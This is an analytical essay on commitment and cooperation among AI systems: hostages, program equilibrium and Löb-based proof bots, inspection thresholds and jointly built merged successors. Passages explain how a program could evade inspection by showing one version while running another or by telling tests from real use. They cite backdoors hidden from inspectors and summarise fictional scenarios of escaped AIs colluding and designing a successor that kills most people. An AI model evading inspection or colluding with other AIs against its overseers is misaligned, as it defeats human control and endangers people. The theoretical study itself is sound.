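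The holder has little reason to kill a hostage once the treaty has failed. Killing cannot undo the breach, and a live hostage is still useful in bargaining. Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in finding a way out of it. A holder may still kill to preserve a reputation for carrying out threats. How much protection hostages gave depends on how often rulers actually did so, which is a historical question.

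Private information also affects H. In another of Schelling's examples, a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her, because a king who did dislike her would have good reason to hide it.

Demanding a more valuable hostage can compensate for a low k, but the giver then risks a larger accidental loss. Raub extends the model to cases in which things go wrong even though nobody cheats. If there is a 2 percent chance that the holder wrongly suspects a breach and never returns the hostage, the giver loses an average of 2 on a hostage worth 100 and 0.2 on one worth 10. A treaty worth 1 to the giver would justify sending only the less valuable hostage.

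A pledge's value to its holder also matters. A deposit of money can compensate the holder for a breach, but it gives the holder a reason to invent one. A king's daughter held hostage may be precious to her father but worth much less to her captor, so the captor has less reason to invent a breach.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea of hostages to trade. Businesses often invest in things that are useful only with one partner, such as a factory that makes parts for a single customer. Once the factory exists, the customer can demand a lower price, and a supplier who foresees this may never build it. Williamson distinguished commitments that protect such a relationship, which usually involve acts by both sides, from one side's threats to gain an advantage over a rival. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) considered contracts and mergers as remedies for the same problem.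 A merger removes the separate owner who would profit from breaking the agreement, but the owners still rely on courts to uphold the merger's terms.

### Marriage as a pledge and a joint stake

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that old enemies exchanged hostages and also married their sons and daughters to each other. A princess who lives at her husband's court is in effect a hostage, because her father's treachery may put her in danger. But the marriage may also produce a child who inherits from both families. Her father would then harm his own grandchild's inheritance by attacking her husband's kingdom.

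This second effect resembles the fitness interdependence between organisms, in which a partner's losses are partly one's own. Suppose an attack would destroy property worth L that an heir of both families would otherwise inherit. Let s be how much the attacker values each unit of the heir's property compared with his own, and q the probability that the heir is born, survives and inherits. The marriage deters the attack if

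kH + qsL ≥ G

If k = 0.1 and H = 50, the danger to the princess contributes 5. If q = 0.5, s = 0.5 and L = 20, the heir's expected loss contributes another 5. Together they deter a breach worth 10. Without the heir, deterring that breach would require a hostage worth 100.

The attack itself causes the heir's loss, so this part of the deterrent does not depend on anyone's willingness to carry out a threat. It depends on births, deaths and inheritance rules, and on whether the ruler cares about a grandchild raised at another court. If the couple have no children, q falls to zero and only the pledge deters an attack.

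### Enforcement by a central power

A sheriff could solve the gunslingers' problem by deterring murder with the threat of punishment. Similarly, two parties who distrust each other can let a third party they both trust hold the stakes. But Schelling adds that they must give this arbiter the power to punish, and that they then need either a reason to trust him or an enforceable promise from him.

Suppose a union's members each own property worth 100 and could gain 10 by cheating. If the central power detects one breach in ten, it must threaten to take all 100 from any member it catches to deter cheating. A central power strong enough to do this can also take 100 from a member that has kept every promise. Members can keep enough force to resist unjust seizure, but then they may also be able to resist deserved punishment.

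Patience can partly restrain the central power from seizing members' property. Suppose the power collects a tax of 5 a year from each member forever. If it values next year's revenue at 96 percent of this year's, each member's taxes are worth 5/0.04 = 125 to it. Seizing the member's property brings 100, so it gains more by continuing to tax. If it values next year's revenue at 90 percent, the taxes are worth 50 and it gains more by seizing the property. A ruler who expects to lose power soon may therefore be dangerous even to obedient members.

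### Whether bargaining or enforcement is the larger obstacle

The die-roll example came from a disagreement about what mainly prevents cooperation. A commenter on Dai's post argued that bargaining over how to split the benefits is a big obstacle for people, as when two children fight over a toy, a married couple argues about the dishes, or countries go to war, and that AIs would face it too. The commenter later suggested that wars happen only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, in which case AIs that could establish it more easily would have fewer wars.

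Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger obstacle. Employees of a large company would often benefit if everyone stopped shirking and building private empires, but nobody can enforce a deal to stop. Universities can easily enforce an agreement to reward published papers, but would find it much harder to enforce one to reward work on the most important problems. Dai used the die roll to answer the suggestion about war. In that example, A and B know the odds and the losses war would bring, and they still fight.

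Fearon's models support Dai on that point, since perfect information does not remove a commitment problem. They also show that enforcement alone would not prevent every war. In the example where A is uncertain of B's costs, A would risk war even if a court could enforce any settlement, because A would still be trying to get the best terms. Another participant doubted that greater intelligence would help with such uncertainty, since the ability to deceive might improve as fast as the ability to detect deception.

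Agreements may also be harder to enforce among AIs. One commenter pointed out that people can't easily hide from punishment because they have bodies, while a program that can copy itself anywhere might break an agreement and escape. This objection applies mainly to penalties after a breach, and less to commitments backed by readable code, if each side can check beforehand what the other will do.

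Better ways of making binding commitments can make bargaining worse. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A seller who would accept $16,000 now has to take that price or lose the sale. But if the seller has meanwhile made a binding promise to accept no less than $19,000, the sale fails, although both would have gained from any price between $16,000 and $19,000.

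## Proofs about programs that read each other's code

In Dai's die-roll example, country B fights because it can foresee that A would attack after losing the roll. Suppose instead that a computer program made A's decisions and that B could read the program. If it instructed A to honour the roll, and A could not change it afterwards, B could safely agree. Game theorists study such arrangements using programs that play on their owners' behalf and can read each other's code before they move.

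### Programs that check for an exact copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. It defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, each able to read the others' code, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, form a program equilibrium. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gets at least 1 point whatever the other does. Tennenholtz also proved that any pair of average scores is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives both players at least 1 and they can reach it by each choosing how often to cooperate. For example, both could submit a program that defects unless the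 two texts match, in which case player 1 cooperates half the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 then averages 4 points and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 gets less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation, but would get at most 1 by switching programs, because the texts would then differ and player 1's program would defect.

Readable code can therefore enforce a lopsided deal as well as a fair one, and the players still have to bargain over which programs to submit. They may also fail to cooperate at all. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, because a player who switches programs alone still faces defection.

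CliqueBot's other weakness is that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and two AI systems from different developers would almost never match. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to examine each one in advance.

A program can also run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Levine describes a remedy in which each program has a small chance of acting without a simulation. Suppose that chance is 5 percent and a program that skips the simulation always cooperates. The chain of simulations then stops after about 20 levels on average, and each program in the chain copies the cooperation of the one below. A program that always defected would be met with cooperation 5 percent of the time and would average 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points,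 well below the 3 points from cooperating.

### Programs that look for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied a version that limits its search for a proof. They named it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" (also called DupocBot).

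A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from fixed axioms and rules, so a computer can check it. DupocBot checks every string of up to k characters to see whether it proves that the other program will cooperate with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects if it doesn't.

As long as the axioms and rules prove only true statements, DupocBot never gets the sucker's payoff, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too. Against a program that always defects, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects. Against one that always cooperates, DupocBot finds a proof and cooperates if k is large enough. A limit of ten characters is too short even for a program this simple, but a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

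DupocBot also defects against a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too complex to analyse within the limit. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards players for writing code that others can check.

### How two copies of DupocBot cooperate

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Critch and colleagues presented this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 percent guessed that neither copy would find a proof, so both would defect. They usually reasoned that the first copy must prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever, which no finite proof could contain.

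But a proof about a program doesn't have to retrace everything the program does. People can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even without adding up every pair. In the same way, a short proof can establish the result of a long search.

The result that makes this possible is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let C be any statement, and let □C mean "C has a proof". Löb's theorem is that

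if the system can prove □C → C, then it can prove C

The arrow means "if ... then". The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a proof system usually cannot prove that it proves only true statements, even if people trust that it does. For most statements, it therefore cannot prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.

DupocBot is an exception because a proof affects what it does. Let C be the statement "both copies cooperate". If C has a proof of at most k characters, each copy will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. This implication follows from the code and can be proved in the proof system. That is the condition Löb's theorem requires, so C has a proof.

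Critch and colleagues summarise the argument behind the theorem in four steps, which run as follows if one ignores the limit on length:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If Ψ has a proof, then both copies cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
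3. If there is a proof that both copies cooperate, they find it and do so. Together with step 2, this shows that if Ψ has a proof, then both copies cooperate. But that is Ψ itself, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, it follows from Ψ that both copies cooperate.

None of these steps assumes that the copies will cooperate. The argument is also finite, so the copies can find such a proof if k is large enough. If k is too small, their searches fail and they both defect. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem.

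The two programs do not have to be identical to cooperate, which removes CliqueBot's main defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves this for two separately written FairBots. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". It follows from their code that □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so it would make both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem again supplies that proof. FairBots in different programming languages can therefore cooperate, and so can some that use different systems of logic.

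Searching every string in alphabetical order would take impossibly long, since the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. But the argument works with any search order, and Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the known proof first, they will finish in a fraction of a second.

FairBot has a different flaw, which is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 points when it could safely have earned 5. Another program, PrudentBot, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends exploiting such programs with the example of a person with a cold, who does not owe the virus a favour for not making them sicker. Still, no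 program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot, the reverse of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that both copies defect, and each copy finds it and therefore defects.

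Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human organisations. Two organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal might stop cooperating once they open their records. If each instead had a policy of cooperating as soon as it could predict the other's cooperation, a joint statement of what their inspectors had found might be enough for them to cooperate, even though it would not be a contract and would add no penalty for betrayal.

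Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but could not prove it. One program looks like the other with cooperation and defection swapped, which suggests they should make opposite moves. But the symmetry is incomplete because the rules of proof inside the two programs are not swapped.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves this by specifying a proof system that treats the two moves alike. The system represents cooperation and defection by the numbers 0 and 1 without fixing which is which, so swapping the two moves throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

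Swapping cooperation and defection in both programs turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The same two programs are still playing each other, but every move is reversed, so they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every value of k. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 5 points and CupodBot gets none.

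Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, using definitions and statements that the researchers designed. About 96,000 of the lines deal with part of step 2 of Löb's argument, where the system proves that a proof exists. When proof length is limited, one has to show that this second proof is not too much longer than the first.

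Such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand. Critch and colleagues gave an example in which a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection, cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program when k is large. If DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects" is true because its condition is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead it to defect, so Löb's theorem applies.

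Some matches are undecided because one program has to prove that another's search will fail, and that proof may be longer than the search allows. For example, a program might cooperate if it finds a proof that it will defect, and defect otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proof false, so the search must fail and the program defects. If every failed search had a short proof of its failure, this program would find a proof that it defects and would then cooperate, which is a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings of 12 programs. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs that a search will fail.

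### Seeing only part of the other program

Real parties would rarely see everything about each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code. These probabilities can range from identifying the opponent with certainty to being the same for every opponent, which reveals nothing.

A program in the model cooperates if it assigns a high enough total probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. This minimum probability is the program's level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, DupocBot cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 80 percent to facing a program it can prove will cooperate.

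Duclaux and colleagues applied the model to eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a signal with a transparency of 0.48 removes about as much uncertainty as one and a half questions.

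They tried two kinds of signal, one that tends to mix up programs that behave alike and one that tends to mix up programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which they found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
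| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when transparency was at or above the threshold, and none did when it was below.

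The exact numbers depend on the payoffs, the choice of eight programs, and an assumed answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but some ranges of low transparency do too, and there is no single threshold.

### Changes the other side cannot see

Partial transparency can support cooperation only if it makes some deviations detectable. Suppose that each player always has an undetectable deviation to any move, meaning they can replace whatever program they planned to submit with one that looks the same to the other side but makes that move. Duclaux and colleagues proved that inspection then doesn't change the possible outcomes, as long as the players don't choose their programs at random. The outcomes of the program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the game without inspection, which are the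 pairs of definite moves from which neither player gains by switching alone.

Suppose that, in a program equilibrium, one player could do better with a different move while the other's move stayed the same. That player could submit a lookalike program that makes the better move. The other program would receive the same information as before, so it would make the same move. The player would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So each player's move must already be a best reply to the other's.

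Conversely, any pair of moves from which neither player gains by switching alone can be played in a program equilibrium. It is enough for each program to make its move regardless of what it observes, because then neither responds to a change in the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pair is mutual defection.

Cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the same argument, that player must defect in any equilibrium of this kind. The other player would get nothing by cooperating and at least 1 point by always defecting, so both defect. An AI system therefore cannot secure cooperation by opening all its code to inspection if its partner can hide a change of plan.

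Inspection depends on whether a change in a program's behaviour would show in the part that is visible. An inspector could read a million lines of code and miss the one that decides whether the program cooperates. Someone could also display one program and run another, and the inspector would not detect this unless they could check which one is running. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing has a similar weakness. A program that cooperates in every test can still defect in any situation outside the tests, so tests deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish them from real interactions.

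### How reliable inspection has to be

Inspection may also catch some cheats and miss others. Suppose that it catches a cheat in advance with probability q, and that the other player then defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cheat gets 1 point if inspection succeeds and 5 if it fails, for an average of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

Cooperating earns 3 points, and cheating earns an average of 5 − 4q. Cheating therefore brings no gain when q is at least one half. It earns 3.4 points at q = 0.4 and 2.6 at q = 0.6. Nobody has to punish the cheat afterwards, because the other player withholds cooperation.

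The relevant q is the chance of detecting the best-hidden cheat available. An inspector who catches 90 percent of ordinary cheats gains little if the other side can choose one that escapes 90 percent of the time. If a cheat is undetectable, q = 0 and cheating earns the full 5 points. This q also differs from the transparency in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, which measures information about the opponent's identity.

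The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. In terms of the payoffs for temptation (T), reward (R) and punishment (P), it is

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In a merger, a party that only pretended to join might take everything the other had handed over. Suppose this raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 100 and lowers the sucker's payoff from 0 to −100, with the other payoffs unchanged. Inspection must then catch a cheat with probability 97/99, or about 98 percent.

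False alarms also matter. Suppose an honest party commits itself, but the other side mistakes it for a cheat and defects. If this happens 10 percent of the time in the original game, cooperating earns an average of only 2.7 points, and q must be at least 0.575. In the merger example, the honest party loses 100 points when there is a false alarm. If the alternative is mutual defection, worth 1 point, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 2 percent.

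Players that learn by trial and error face a related threshold. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player has an adjustable number. Raising it makes that player more likely to cooperate, and also makes the other more likely to cooperate in response. The coupling, γ, is the strength of the second effect relative to the first.

Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who becomes one percentage point more likely to cooperate lowers its own average payoff by 0.015 and raises the other player's by 0.035. A selfish player therefore gains by becoming slightly more cooperative if γ is above 0.015/0.035 = 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, selfish learning leads towards defection.

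Todorov and colleagues found the same threshold when small neural networks determined how the players responded to each other. But networks that started with no coupling and had to learn it did not reliably reach cooperation. The model also assumes that each player's behaviour can depend on the other's exact numbers.

### Limits in principle

No procedure can correctly predict what every possible program will do. If a procedure could always predict whether a program would cooperate, someone could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

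Agreements are still possible between programs that are easy to analyse. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. DupocBot defects if it has found no proof within its limit that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against some programs that would have cooperated.

A party that wants to cheat can also deliberately make its program hard to analyse. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a party can hide behaviour in some neural networks even from an inspector who has the network's full description. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a hidden rule enters a network only through the labels on its training examples, an inspector with full access can reconstruct the rule from as many labelled examples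 as the training used.

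## Models of a merged goal and a jointly built successor

An AI system that inspects a rival's network may miss a rule the rival has hidden there. Dai's proposal for an AI merger reduces this danger by having the two systems build a third together and give it everything they own. They must first agree on the successor's goal, then build it and hand over their resources without either keeping anything back.

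### The weighted sum

Suppose one parent wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks, and call their utility functions U₁ and U₂. A plan for the successor is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one parent without being worse for the other. The parents have no reason to choose a plan that isn't Pareto-optimal, since some other plan would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither.

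A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi narrows the choice. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a version for a machine that serves two owners. If the owners have the same beliefs about what each plan would lead to, a Pareto-optimal machine maximises the expected value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed numbers, neither of them negative, that add up to 1.

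The proof is easiest to see on a graph. Each plan is a point, with its average value to the first parent on the horizontal axis and its average value to the second on the vertical axis. The successor can also choose between two plans at random, which adds every point on the straight line between them, so the points fill a shape with no dents. At any point on the shape's upper right edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which no other plan scores higher than the one at that point.

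For example, suppose plan A is worth 100 to the first parent and nothing to the second, plan C is the reverse, and plan B is worth 70 to each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, plan A scores 60, plan B 70 and plan C 40. Plan B scores highest whenever the first parent's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch treats Harsanyi's theorem as a description, not as moral advice. He had expected many appealing ways of combining people's preferences, but a lot of them turned out to be weighted sums. The theorem does not determine which weights to use. No thumbtack AI would agree to Plan A, even though it is Pareto-optimal.

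### Weights, shares and ties

Giving one parent's goal a weight of 0.6 in the merged goal does not give that parent 60% of the resources. Suppose the parents own 100 units of matter, each of which can make one paperclip or one thumbtack, and one parent scores a point per paperclip while the other scores a point per thumbtack. With weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, each unit adds more to the merged score as a paperclip, so the successor makes 100 paperclips and no thumbtacks. With equal weights, every division scores 50, so the successor has no preference among them. No pair of weights makes it prefer a 60–40 split to all others.

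The edge of the graph is a straight line in this case, so the parents need a tie-breaking rule. They could give the successor equal weights and tell it to divide the matter 60 to 40 whenever the scores are tied. Or they could hold a lottery that produces a pure paperclip AI with probability 0.6 and a pure thumbtack AI with probability 0.4. Both methods give each parent the same average result. A parent that has already handed over its forces could not attack after losing the lottery, unlike the loser of Dai's die roll.

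*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves. The edge may already be curved if each extra item matters less to a parent than the one before. If each parent values its items at the square root of their number, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the paperclip parent 69 units, and weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 are needed to give it 60.

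Utility functions also have no natural unit. If the thumbtack AI counted ten points for every thumbtack, it would make the same choices as before. But a successor that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 would now score each thumbtack at 4 and each paperclip at 0.6, so it would make only thumbtacks. The parents therefore have to agree on a common scale before they can bargain over weights, such as 0 points for getting nothing they want and 100 for getting everything.

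Later discoveries can also change what each parent gets under fixed weights. If the successor in the first example learned to make two thumbtacks from one unit, a unit would score 0.8 as thumbtacks and 0.6 as a paperclip, and the paperclip parent would go from getting everything to getting nothing. Parents that dislike this risk could guarantee each other a minimum, which would somewhat reduce total output.

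### How bargaining strength sets the weights

Each parent will compare a proposed merger with what it could get by refusing. In an invented example, the stake is worth 100, the stronger parent has a 60 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. War is then worth 50 to the stronger parent and 30 to the weaker, so both prefer a merger that gives the stronger parent between 50 and 70 to war.

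If the two parents split equally the 20 points they save by avoiding war, the stronger gets 60 and the weaker gets 40. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war, gives the same split, because (x − 50)(70 − x), where x is the stronger parent's share, is largest at x = 60.

These shares match the odds of winning, as in Alexander's story of the values handshake, but only because war would do equal damage to both sides. If it did 30 of damage to the stronger parent and 10 to the weaker, war would be worth 30 to each. An equal split of the 40 saved by avoiding war would then give each parent 50, even though the odds were still 60 to 40. So a weaker AI can gain weight in the merged goal if it can do more damage.

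In an online discussion of AI mergers, one participant objected that the prospect of a merger would set off an arms race before the talks. Another replied that the AIs would merge immediately on the terms the race would have led to, and so avoid spending resources on it. This would require each AI to predict what the other would have built.

A parent can also gain by exaggerating how well it would do alone, a problem Critch leaves for future work. If war is worth 30 points to the weaker parent but it convinces the stronger parent that the figure is 36, they appear to save only 14 points by avoiding war. An equal split of those savings gives the weaker parent 43 points, 3 more than it would have got by telling the truth.

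Sometimes a parent has a hidden advantage, such as a weapon that would lose its value if the other side knew how it worked. A participant in the same discussion suggested that the other side could write a clause into the successor granting that parent a larger share if the successor confirmed that the weapon existed. A critic answered that asking for the clause would warn the other side to look for a weapon. The successor would also need control of both sides' resources before anyone knew the final terms, because otherwise the loser could refuse them.

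When more than two AIs merge, the order of joining can matter. Suppose two AIs merge with equal weights, and their successor then merges with a third AI, again with equal weights. The third has a weight of 1/2 and the first two have 1/4 each, so every AI would rather join last. Weights based on what each AI contributes would avoid this, if the AIs could agree on how to measure contributions.

Even without deception or latecomers, the parents have to choose among many acceptable deals. *Conceptual problems with utility functions* illustrates this with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The game has many Pareto-optimal outcomes and no clear way to choose between them.

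### Parents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parents agree on the facts. Critch worked out what happens when they disagree. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

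If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each thinks they have a 0.9 probability of getting it, so each values this plan at 0.9 × 30 = 27 and would choose it over an equal split.

No robot with fixed weights would carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob gets the whole cake, and if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, they get half each. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch shows that breaking the tie by colour still leaves one of them worse off than under the bet.

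For a machine to be Pareto-optimal when its owners disagree, Critch proved, it must use each owner's own beliefs to judge what is good for that owner. It must also multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that this owner's beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. The ratio of the weights becomes

w₁P₁(observations) : w₂P₂(observations)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice's weight is now 0.9, which is above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

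Small differences in accuracy add up, so an AI that forecasts slightly worse than its partner can lose most of its influence. Suppose two AIs start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and ten events then occur one after another. If the first AI had given each event a probability of 50 percent and the second 60 percent, the first AI's weight falls to about 0.2.

Critch told Filan that he does not think people should do things this way, and that the process could lead to many bad outcomes. He studies it because a plan that leaves gains unused may be worth less to one party than refusing, and then the deal fails needlessly. For example, if war is worth 25 to each of Alice and Bob, they will accept the bet, worth 27, but will go to war rather than accept an equal split, worth 20.

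Critch and Russell add that such a contract helps only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after someone has lost the bet. Parents that had merged completely would have no separate forces to back out with.

The weights shift only if the parents still disagree when they design the successor. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that rational agents cannot disagree if they started from the same beliefs and their current beliefs are common knowledge. Critch thinks people fall far short of these conditions. Two AIs that pooled all their data might come closer, though different training could leave them with different starting beliefs. One of them might also hold back information to trade it for a larger weight.

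In the discussion under *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai responded to Critch's result by suggesting that if AIs often merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging. When two agents that use such a procedure merge, the result is another agent that uses it, much as adding two whole numbers gives another whole number. Dai thought updateless decision theory might already qualify, but said he had not spent much time on the question. An agent that follows this theory uses its starting beliefs to choose a complete plan for every situation it might face, and does not revise the plan's aims as evidence comes in.

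One step in Critch's proof suggests why this might work. If each parent judges complete plans from the start, using its own beliefs, the best plan does maximise a weighted sum with fixed weights. With equal weights, the cake bet scores 27 and the equal split scores 20. The weights appear to shift only when the robot recalculates what to do after seeing the cake. An updateless successor could keep its weights fixed and still give Alice the cake if it looked red. On this reading, Dai's suggestion keeps the merged agent's form simple, but the parent with worse forecasts still loses out.

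Neither account deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what an agent already knows, such as the result of a long calculation. Computers, like people, can change their beliefs just by thinking for longer. Critch told Filan that this omission was a major shortcoming of his own framework.

### Building the successor together

Once the parents have agreed on a goal, they need a procedure that neither can exploit. A participant in the online discussion of mergers proposed joint construction, which has four steps:

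1. The parents negotiate a design for the successor.
2. They build it at a site that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both parents shut down, and the successor pursues their combined goal.

Checking a new system should be easier than checking either parent. An existing AI has had years of training and operation out of its rival's sight. The rival would have to exclude every hidden rule that could have been added in that time, then confirm that the program it was shown was the one in control. With a new system, both parents see each part being added, and either can reject a part it does not understand. They can also choose a slightly less efficient design because it is easier to check.

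Building the successor jointly makes it harder for either parent to corrupt it undetected, because each has to act while the other is watching. But a more capable parent might propose a design with a flaw that only it could recognise, like the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues studied. The parents also have to check the chips and tools used to build the successor.

Neither parent can learn what the other has hidden elsewhere by monitoring the construction site. An AI could keep back weapons, computers or a copy of itself. It could also drag out the talks while its position improved. Another participant pointed out that either parent could cheat at the last step, the shutdown, because each would prefer the other to shut down first. This matters less if the successor controls nearly everything by then.

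*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes how gradual replacement could discourage cheating. Suppose two countries are replacing their AIs with a jointly designed one, and one country breaks the deal when the work is 30 percent complete. It then has to fight all of the other country's infrastructure and the 30 percent of its own that already runs the new AI. Although either country can easily hide a few datacentres, the new AI will help find them once it is running on most of that country's infrastructure.

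In the story, an American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart propose to end an arms race by jointly designing a successor called Consensus-1, which the governments believe will want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch the United States replace every chip that runs Agent-5, and China goes through a similar process. But Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, neither of which cares about people, and it later kills nearly everyone. The monitors can confirm that the old chips are gone, but the governments have no independent way to check what goals Consensus-1 will pursue.

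According to the scenario, designing such a successor is impossible today. It would require solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. In the story, the AIs have solved this problem for their own purposes, so each can trust the design.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, describes a looser merger. An escaped American AI, Agent-4, and a Chinese one, Deep-1, combine hundreds of thousands of their running copies into one interdependent organisation, so that neither can defect. They keep their separate identities, and the arrangement soon breaks down when the Chinese company freezes every copy derived from Agent-4. If the two had jointly built a successor instead, there would be no separate parent for an outsider to remove.

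### How much detection a merger needs

The earlier bargaining example, whose figures are only illustrative, can show how good the monitoring has to be. The stake is 100, the parents have agreed on shares of 60 and 40, and war would leave them with 50 and 30. Now suppose a parent that secretly keeps its forces takes everything unless the other parent catches it, in which case they go to war.

A parent that cheats is caught with probability q. If the stronger parent cheats, it gets an average of 50q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 50q, which is no more than its honest share of 60 when q is at least 0.80. If the weaker parent cheats, it gets an average of 30q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 70q, which is no more than its honest share of 40 when q is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

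| | Stronger parent | Weaker parent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest merger | 60 | 40 |
| War | 50 | 30 |
| Successful cheating | 100 | 100 |
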